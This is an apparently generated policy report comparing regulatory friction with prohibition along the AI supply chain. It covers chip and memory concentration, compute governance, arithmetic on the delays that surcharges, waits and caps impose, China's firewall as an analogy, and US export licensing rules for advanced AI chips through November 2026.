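# Regulatory friction along the AI supply chain: controls on chips, cloud training, model distribution and high-risk uses, compared with prohibition

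## The AI supply chain and the meaning of regulatory friction

Regulatory friction is the cost, delay or uncertainty that a rule adds to an activity without prohibiting it. In AI policy, it comes from measures such as government licences for exporting advanced chips, identity checks on customers who rent computing power, legal duties for very large training runs, and special obligations for firms that use AI to hire staff or score credit. Governments can combine these measures to slow or steer how AI is built and used. A prohibition, by contrast, makes the activity unlawful and offers no way to obtain permission.

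Governments attach such rules to particular points in the AI supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, describe it as a network of organisations. One organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is downstream. They prefer "network" to "chain" because many firms hold several positions at once. Microsoft, for example, rents out computing power, develops models and sells access to models that other companies trained. Still, following a single model from chip to user shows where a regulator could intervene.

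### From chip to product

The French company Mistral AI released the model Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. It trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*.

The path starts with chip design. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, chips from the American firm Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and chips from Google and Amazon provide much of the remainder. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a preprint on concentration in the industry, cites analysts who put the leading firm's share of AI chips at 86%. The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon build chips for their own data centres and seldom sell them.

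Nvidia has other companies make its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called packaging.

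Supply has been tighter at some of these steps than at others. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory did, and the memory shortage will probably last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). AI chips use only about a tenth of the world's most advanced processor wafers, so a chip designer short of wafers can outbid phone makers for them, while one short of memory has to wait for new capacity to be built. A rule that withholds memory should therefore hurt designers more than one that withholds wafers, for as long as the shortage lasts.

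Finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. In December 2025, OpenAI had access to the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. That figure covers research, training and serving users, so it is not directly comparable with Mistral's 3,800 newer chips, but OpenAI's capacity is clearly much larger.

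During training, the chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Mistral at first kept its model's weights private. From 6 October users could access a preview over the network, which made it a hosted model. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that on 29 October, after further training, Mistral posted the weights on Hugging Face, a site for downloading models. Since then it has been an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run. Microsoft also offers it as a hosted service.

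The last stage is use in a product, often several suppliers later. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives an example of four tools, each feeding the next: a text-recognition tool, a text-extraction tool, a program that predicts the quality of job candidates, and a hiring tool. A rejected applicant may never learn that the first three tools exist.

Akimitsu compares most of these stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is 10,000 times the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which the last column below shows for Akimitsu's figures.

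| Stage | Main firms | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | 86% | no figure | no figure |
| Lithography machines | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | 92% (all Taiwan) | no figure | no figure |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (largest) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
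| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of leading models | a dozen providers | 19% (largest) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

A regulator who starts upstream has only a handful of firms to deal with, though they are spread across the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The bottom row needs some caution because it rests on traffic through one service, OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many different models. Many developers compete in the model market, but most of them answer to either the Chinese or the American government. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models in Akimitsu's sample, and American ones released 68.

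### Why so many controls start with computing power

The usual case for regulating hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that compute, the computing power used to train or run models, has four properties that make it governable.

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building with heavy cooling and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023.
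- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while one customer's work occupies the chip nobody else's can.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, as the table above shows, and newcomers need many years and billions of dollars to enter.

Data and algorithms score lower on this scale because anyone can copy a published dataset or method almost for free. Sastry and colleagues give weights, the product of training, a mixed rating: low on detectability, low on quantifiability, medium on excludability and high on concentration. Mistral Large 4 shows why excludability is only medium. Mistral could cut off any user while the weights were on its own servers, but it could not retrieve the copies once strangers had downloaded them. The high rating for concentration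 refers to how few organisations can produce a leading model, not to how many people can hold a copy afterwards.

Uses are even harder to govern. Sastry and colleagues do not rate them on the same scale, but they argue that regulators cannot reliably find every place where a model is running, because running one copy takes little computing power compared with training and even unpublished weights can be stolen. By the same reasoning, uses also lack the other properties. There is no agreed unit for counting them, many thousands of firms put AI into products, and a supplier can shut out a user only if the model is hosted.

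Hardware still limits use to some extent. Mistral recommends four data-centre processors for running Large 4 even in compressed form, which rules out most private owners. That limit is weakening, though. Lautier notes that outside engineers have compressed the file further so that it fits on a top-end desktop computer, though nobody has published a measurement of how much quality the model loses.

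Proponents of the argument concede that it has limits. An owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of a data centre does not reveal which models run there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts the case for compute but warns that developers may come to use different kinds of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that current policies assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. The four properties make a good case for controls on large training runs, but a much weaker one for controls on the people who run a finished model.

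### Friction, prohibition, tax and report

A tax raises the price of an activity by an amount the payer can calculate in advance. Anyone who pays it can proceed immediately, for any purpose, without an official reviewing the case. The controls along the AI supply chain resemble a tax only in adding cost. They also involve delays, conditions on who the customer is, and some chance of refusal.

Akimitsu shows why taxing an input differs from refusing to supply it. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so a 50% tax on an input that accounts for 2% of the cost adds only about 1%. Refusing to supply the input stops production, whatever the producer is willing to pay. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost and that China produces almost alone. Chips are a much larger share of an AI developer's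 spending, so a chip tax would hurt, but a rich developer could pay it and carry on, which it could not do if suppliers refused to sell it chips.

Under a bare reporting duty, a firm files its report and proceeds without waiting for an answer. This requires some clerical work and keeps officials informed. The American chip rule of November 2026 combines a licensing requirement with a reporting duty. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need a government licence, but recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt and only report each month, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Two buyers of the same chip in the same country can therefore face different requirements.

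A licensing rule under which officials refuse every application is friction in form, because the law provides a procedure for getting permission, but it is a prohibition in effect. If the chance of approval is nine in ten, applicants lose some time and money. If it is one in ten, most will not bother to apply, but a firm with a strong case can still get a licence, and others may change their plans to qualify. If it is zero, no fee, safeguard or length of wait changes the outcome. The applicant can only give up, move to another supplier or country, or break the law, which are the same choices a ban leaves. A rule under which officials never answer applications has the same effect. The remaining difference from a ban is that officials can start granting licences without a change in the law.

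Real rules fall at various points between friction and prohibition. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, required officials to presume approval for many countries up to a national cap and to presume denial for more sensitive ones, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The department announced that it would not enforce the rule and has since withdrawn it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A presumption of denial still allows exceptions, so determining whether a rule amounts to a ban requires looking at the record of decisions made under it. Journalists tend to judge rules by their effect. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), for example, describes the United States as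 banning sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, although American export controls work through licence requirements.

Whether a control counts as friction or prohibition depends partly on the activity being considered. A Chinese company that can never get a licence to buy a particular chip is prohibited from buying it, but not from training a model, because it may be able to rent the same chip abroad or buy a weaker one at home. For training, the ban on that chip is friction. Much of the dispute over whether a control "works" comes from people measuring it against different activities.

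### Two kinds of licence

A government licence permits an activity such as an export or transfer, while a model licence sets the private terms on which a developer lets others use its model. Mistral's licence for Large 4 allows anyone to modify the model and build it into a commercial product, but a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to sell access to the model as a service, news.at reports. Mistral wrote that condition, can waive it for a price, and would have to enforce it itself. By contrast, a firm that exports chips without a government licence breaks the law even if its supplier consented.

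A developer's terms and government controls can apply to the same weights. The Diffusion Rule would have required a US government licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, so a foreign cloud company that wanted to host such a model would have needed both an agreement with the developer and the US government's permission.

### What the controls are for

Governments pursue at least four aims with these controls. The first is to hold back a rival, as the United States does when it controls chips to keep an edge over China. The second is to prevent misuse, such as the design of a pathogen or a cyberweapon. In a 2023 interview summarised by the United States Studies Centre, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, proposed that cloud providers screen their customers and the computations they run for this purpose. The third is to gain time for safety work by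 slowing AI development overall. Sastry and colleagues list the pace of AI progress among the things that controls on compute could change. The fourth is to protect people affected by an AI system's decisions, which is why the European Union's AI Act places duties on systems for hiring or credit.

A control can serve one of these aims and do nothing for another. Screening by cloud providers may catch a customer who tries to train a dangerous model on rented chips, but it will miss someone who downloads such a model and runs it at home. Rules on hiring software may protect applicants without delaying any large training run. A delay that applies to only one country's developers allows some time for safety work there but risks helping a rival elsewhere.

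American controls on high-bandwidth memory denied a scarce component to Chinese buyers but did little to delay AI development worldwide. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million units to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new controls closed off that market. Epoch AI estimates that four American chip designers consumed nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025, so the memory that Chinese buyers could no longer get was used elsewhere.

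## How added cost, delay and caps slow a developer

A rule that makes computing power more expensive delays when a developer with a growing budget can afford a given amount of compute, but does not stop the developer from getting there. The length of the delay can be worked out with a short calculation, which is this report's own and not a published estimate.

Suppose the compute a developer can afford grows by a factor g each year, and a control multiplies its price by m. The same money then buys only 1/m as much. The developer catches up with its old plan for any given training run once growth has made up the factor m, which takes d years, where g to the power d equals m. Taking natural logarithms gives:

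delay in years = ln(m) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a doubled price delays a developer by about 5 months. A 25% surcharge, like the American one on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, adds a delay of about 1.7 months, and even a tenfold price adds only 17. Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold, which gives a delay of between a little over 4.5 and 6 months for a doubled price.

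### Better algorithms

Developers also learn to get more out of the same compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency, meaning performance per FLOP, improves about threefold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, that makes 15-fold annual growth in what a developer can achieve. At that rate, doubling the price of compute delays a developer by about 3 months.

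The threefold figure is one of many published estimates, which run from 1.1 to 300 times a year according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That article's own estimate is "several times per year". Some of the spread comes from measuring different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and gets 1.6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates capability scores to training compute and gives a central estimate of 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest training run that has matched each level of capability, which is closer to what a follower needs than to what a leader needs. The growth rate enters the formula through a logarithm, so the resulting delay varies less than the estimates do. A doubled price delays a developer by 4 months at Gundlach's rate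 and 1.5 months at MIRI's.

All these delays assume that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on what the developer pays for chips. That is doubtful, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes instead that compute for experiments alone sets the pace of algorithmic progress. Putting a doubled price into its equations brings the long-run delay back to 5 months (again the author's arithmetic). The developer can then afford only the experiments and training runs it could otherwise have afforded 5 months earlier, so its algorithms fall 5 months behind as well. A developer that can borrow its rivals' published methods probably faces a delay of between 3 and 5 months.

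*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a different model of research, in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress and better models speed up work on their successors. At full speed, a developer crosses the paper's full capability scale in about 18 months. Doubling the cost of compute would stretch that to about 22 months. The paper assumes that compute doubles every 6 months, so the simple formula would predict a delay of 6 months instead of 4. The paper's delay is shorter because the effect of a slower pace builds up over time, so near milestones slip less than distant ones.

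### A price, a repeated wait and a cap

A surcharge delays a milestone by the same amount whether it is due next spring or in 2030, but the lag from a waiting period can grow with each generation of models. If a developer takes six months over each generation and must then wait a month for approval, every cycle lasts seven months. After six generations the developer is six months behind. Its compute grows by a factor of about 4 a year instead of 5.

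This holds only if work stops during the wait. A developer that prepares the next generation while officials review the current one loses the month only once, much as it would with a surcharge. The same is true of a developer that keeps buying chips during the wait, if it can use the extra chips to make the next model larger. A rule that forbids further training until approval therefore slows a developer far more than one that delays only the release, even if the official wait is the same.

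Under a cap, the developer's compute stops growing. An uncapped rival that starts level trains with 5 times as much compute after one year, 25 times after two and 125 times after three. The table shows the author's calculations of the resulting delays, in months, for milestones that an unhindered developer would reach after one, two and three years. They assume 15-fold annual growth without a cap, fivefold from compute and threefold from algorithms. The capped developer keeps only the growth from algorithms.

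| Control | Milestone at 1 year | Milestone at 2 years | Milestone at 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% surcharge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubled price | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One-month wait on a six-month cycle | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Compute capped at today's level | 18 | 35 | 53 |

The bottom row probably overstates the capped developer's progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that algorithmic gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study had put the gain over a decade at 22,000 times, but for training runs of 10^16 FLOP it could be as little as 20 times, less than the gain from better hardware. Today's frontier runs are about ten orders of magnitude larger, so those numbers do not apply to them, but a developer held at one scale should still expect to miss some of what its rivals discover as they scale up.

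Whitfill and colleagues' model also suggests a larger slowdown. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. They derive that its growth rate is proportional to that of research compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon. They then apply OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which its compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, agents that can handle month-long tasks then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay is seven years if the required success rate is 80%. A cap sets compute growth to zero, which in this model ends exponential progress, although slower gains continue.

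The evidence for that proportionality is thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication of it on 30 data points from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and do not consider the good fit decisive. Adding human researchers to the theoretical model only slightly weakens the effect of halving compute growth, which then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. A more serious limitation is that the model excludes the possibility that AI systems do enough of the research to keep progress accelerating without more compute.

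A capped developer's progress could still speed up if AI made its research productive enough, unless a shortage of compute for experiments held it back. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the threshold. In their calibration, progress would keep accelerating with compute and staff held constant if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability made research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, and it has been rising. They stress that both the data and the model are uncertain.

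A cap also fails to keep a developer's capability below a fixed level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. A capped developer benefits from both, so it eventually reaches its rival's current level, but by then the rival's models have improved too.

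The widening gap serves a government that wants to hold back a rival. But a government that wants nobody to train a model above some dangerous level has to keep lowering the cap, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. The paper argues that controls on compute would probably stop being feasible if a single consumer graphics chip were eventually enough to train such a model.

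### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Recent behaviour suggests that developers spend more when computing prices rise, whereas the formula assumes that a control leaves their budgets unchanged. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). With a fixed budget and fivefold growth, that should have delayed a developer by about two months. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose demand was the most likely cause of the rise, signed for more capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay up to 15 billion dollars a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another.

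A developer that can borrow enough can shorten a delay by spending more. If the price of compute doubles and the developer raises its spending by half, the delay falls from 5 months to about 2. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of that debt carries some guarantee from Google or the chip supplier Broadcom, but investors lent $4.5 billion without one, at 8.5% interest.

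Paying more for compute can still strain a developer's budget. Epoch AI estimates cited in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) put compute for research and for serving users at 57% to 70% of total spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai. Buying the same amount at double the price would raise their total costs by 57% to 70%, while a 25% surcharge would add 14% to 18%. If every developer responds to a shortage by bidding more, the price of chips rises without any increase in supply.

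Developers can also do without some of the chips. They can move computing capacity from customers to research, giving up the revenue, or train for longer on a smaller cluster. Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, though runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and frontier developers may reach that limit around 2027. Developers can also switch to suppliers the control doesn't cover. A surcharge they can avoid this way delays them only by the time and cost of switching.

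Developers' compute may not keep growing fivefold a year either. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole, but once they occupy most of the world's capacity, their compute can grow no faster than the world's supply. The total power of AI chips sold each quarter now rises 2.5-fold a year. The same surcharge delays developers more when their growth is slower, and at that rate a doubled price would delay a developer by 9 months instead of 5.

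### Whom friction stops

In the cases so far, the developer pays, waits and carries on, but many people give up when faced with a small obstacle. Some of the best evidence on who gives up comes from Chinese internet censorship. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Roberts, 2017) divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear works through the threat of punishment and flooding through distraction. Friction means that information takes more time or money to reach, as when the Great Firewall blocks foreign websites.

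Anyone in China can get round the Firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that reroutes internet traffic, but surveys that Roberts cites found only 3% to 5% of urban residents using one. Many who knew about VPNs but did not use one said they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much bother. Very few mentioned fear. VPN users were richer, younger and better educated, which is why Roberts calls the Firewall a regressive tax. Her book *Censored* (2018) argues that a porous barrier serves the government better than a perfect one would. She said in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* that such a barrier lets people reach the information they really want and discourages most others from looking.

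Surveys cannot settle whether people stay behind China's Great Firewall because of the cost of crossing it or because they have little wish to. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested this by removing the cost. Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in November 2015 and set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get past the Firewall. They gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool that normally cost $25 a month. Some students also received four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign news sites and then through quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers they could find on the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

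Free access alone did very little. Only 55% of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, whereas 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated the account within a week. Students without encouragement spent almost no time on blocked news sites. The newsletters made no visible difference, but the quizzes did, and students who had taken them kept reading after the payments stopped, averaging 3.4 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. At the end, about 23% of the encouraged group paid to keep the tool. Nearly 21% of the students without encouragement also intended to renew, though they had read hardly any news, so the tool must have had other attractions. Chen and Yang warn against generalising from elite students to the rest of China.

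A leading AI developer is more like the 331 students who had already bought a tool to get around the Firewall than those who left a free one unused, because it knows what it wants and can pay for it. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Ordinary paperwork and fees won't deter such a company from getting advanced chips. The Firewall works mostly by discouraging people, and that effect is largely missing here.

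Regulatory friction should work better on developers with less money or a weaker motive, such as university groups, hobbyists and firms for which an older chip or another developer's model is nearly as good. Fixed costs are especially hard on them. A compliance bill of 1 million dollars would be 0.01% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter, but a fifth of a start-up's 5 million dollar compute budget. A rule meant for the largest developers can drive out mainly small ones unless it exempts them.

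Roberts also found that friction works worst when a government suddenly takes away something people already use. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, mainland use of the site fell, but people downloaded VPNs (millions of them, she and a co-author believe) and then visited other blocked sites too. A developer that has built its software around one company's chips has a similarly strong reason to look for a way around a new control on them.

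Evasion is harder for a developer, however, because it needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide, whereas Chen and Yang's students could set up their tool in under a minute. Roberts observes that the Chinese government uses fear to control journalists and other prominent people, who are few and easy to watch, and friction to control everybody else. Large AI developers are also few and easy to watch, so they probably obey a rule more because they fear punishment than because evading it is inconvenient.

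## Export licences for advanced chips

The United States requires a government licence for some exports of advanced AI chips, depending on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who owns the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rules of this kind in October 2022 and has changed them repeatedly since.

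### From the chip to the decision

The exporter first calculates the chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a seller can't lower the score by quoting the speed at a different precision.

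Export controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's. They also cover chips with a TPP of only 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. BIS added the density test in October 2023 because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). If Nvidia split the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 4,000 and avoid the first test but not the second. Ten equal chips would avoid both because each would have a TPP below 1,600, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

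BIS requires a licence for shipments of these chips to about 45 countries whoever the buyer is, up from about 40 before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The exporter must also find out where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If that is China or another country under a US arms embargo, the sale needs a licence whatever the destination. Germany is not one of the 45 or so countries, but under this rule an exporter needs a licence to sell there to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, though not to a German-owned one.

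These duties continue after the first sale. A German owner who resells an H100 to a buyer in China also needs a US licence. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but US law covers them because their production relies on American technology. Building a chip into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the control, as National Law Review points out.

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies under one of three standards: presumption of approval, case-by-case review, or presumption of denial. The table shows how the rules applied to an H100 in early December 2026. The standard for Vietnam dates from October 2023.

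| Buyer | Licence needed? | Review standard |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No | none |
| Chinese-owned company in Germany | Yes | Denial presumed |
| Company in China, chip exported from the US with the required certificates | Yes | Case by case |
| Company in China, any other route | Yes | Denial presumed |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| American company in Malaysia | No, but the seller reports monthly | none |
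| Approved company in the United Arab Emirates | No | none |
| Other local company in the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Approval presumed |
| Vietnamese company in Vietnam | Yes | Approval presumed |

Since November 2026, chips have also needed a licence if they are for a data centre, in any country, that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that filling in an application takes 29.7 minutes. The estimate excludes the time spent investigating the customer and waiting for an answer. In the same document, BIS expected about 100 more applications a year after it moved some chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a reasonable chance of approval.

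### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions of its best chips that had slower connections, the A800 and H800, and sold them to China without a licence. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test, which brought both chips under control. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

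BIS expected further attempts to design around the limits, so it created what Mondaq calls a "grey zone" for somewhat weaker chips. Exporters had to notify officials before shipping them, and BIS could impose a licence requirement later. The zone's boundaries include a TPP of 2,400 and, separately, a TPP of at least 1,600 combined with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below both. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. But its memory is faster than the H100's, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. How fast a chip runs a finished model often depends more on how fast it can read the weights from memory than on how fast it calculates, and TPP doesn't measure memory speed. So although the H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP, it was much more than 15% as useful for serving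 customers.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory through its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). This made it harder for Chinese firms to build an equivalent of Nvidia's H20 chip, but Nvidia could still sell them the H20 itself. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. The government agreed to allow sales again that summer.

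A published performance limit lets companies that want to comply know which chips need a licence, but it also lets designers make chips that fall just below it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can respond by adding another metric each time such a chip appears, or by keeping some discretion over chips near the limit. Either approach makes the rules less predictable, even for buyers with no connection to China.

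### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for favoured buyers. Eighteen allies in the first tier, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could have received chips without a licence. This tier left out Poland, Portugal and Israel, although all three are close American partners. Most other countries were in a second tier, which was subject to national caps, and countries under arms embargoes were in the third.

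Several exceptions eased the restrictions on the second tier. According to Mondaq, a buyer could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud companies could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule would hardly have affected a university in the second tier, but a government planning a national computing centre could have reached the cap.

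BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Companies were due to start complying two days later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", in a statement quoted by Kharon. BIS promised a replacement but gave no date.

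The announcement left companies unsure of the law because the rule's text remained in the regulations. Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren formally asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release announcing the change was itself a rule. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad dated from 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it into the new worldwide requirement, so when BIS stopped enforcing the new parts, companies asked whether the old part still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replied in guidance of 31 May 2026 that it did. By then, chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell processors may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

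### Selling the H200 to China

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but faster memory. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to Baker McKenzie, the government collects this money as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. It probably uses an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

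BIS changed its review standard to match on 15 January 2026. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions with room to spare. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several further conditions:

- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and exports must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
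- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places.

The 50% limit depends on American demand. If Nvidia ships 300,000 H200s to American customers, it can ship at most 150,000 to China. Once American customers move on to newer chips, the limit stops rising, even if Chinese companies want more and will pay the surcharge. By the previous section's calculation, the 25% charge alone delays a developer by less than two months. The quantity limit and the possibility of refusal probably constrain developers more.

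An American licence also doesn't guarantee a sale, because the Chinese government decides what its companies may import. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials held back H200 shipments while the government pressed companies to buy domestic chips. American licensing figures alone therefore would not show how many chips China received.

### The shipment rules of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the replacement for the Diffusion Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Shipments already in transit could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

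The rule rescinds the Diffusion Rule's tiers and its worldwide licence requirement. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries to which exports need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other officials (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Officials review applications for these five countries case by case, considering American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

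A Malaysian buyer's chances of getting a licence therefore depend partly on its government's conduct. BIS has warned that it may impose further licence requirements or restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has already promised to tell its data centres not to serve companies on an American blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

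The monthly reports that exempt sales to American companies from licensing must name the recipient and its ultimate parent, and give the model, TPP and number of chips shipped. For everyone else in the five countries, the new system is in some ways stricter than the Diffusion Rule would have been. That rule put all five in its second tier, which had a presumption of approval up to a national cap. The new system has no cap, but it also has no presumption of approval and no exception for small orders. A Thai university that wants 100 H100s now needs a licence, which it would not have needed under the Diffusion Rule.

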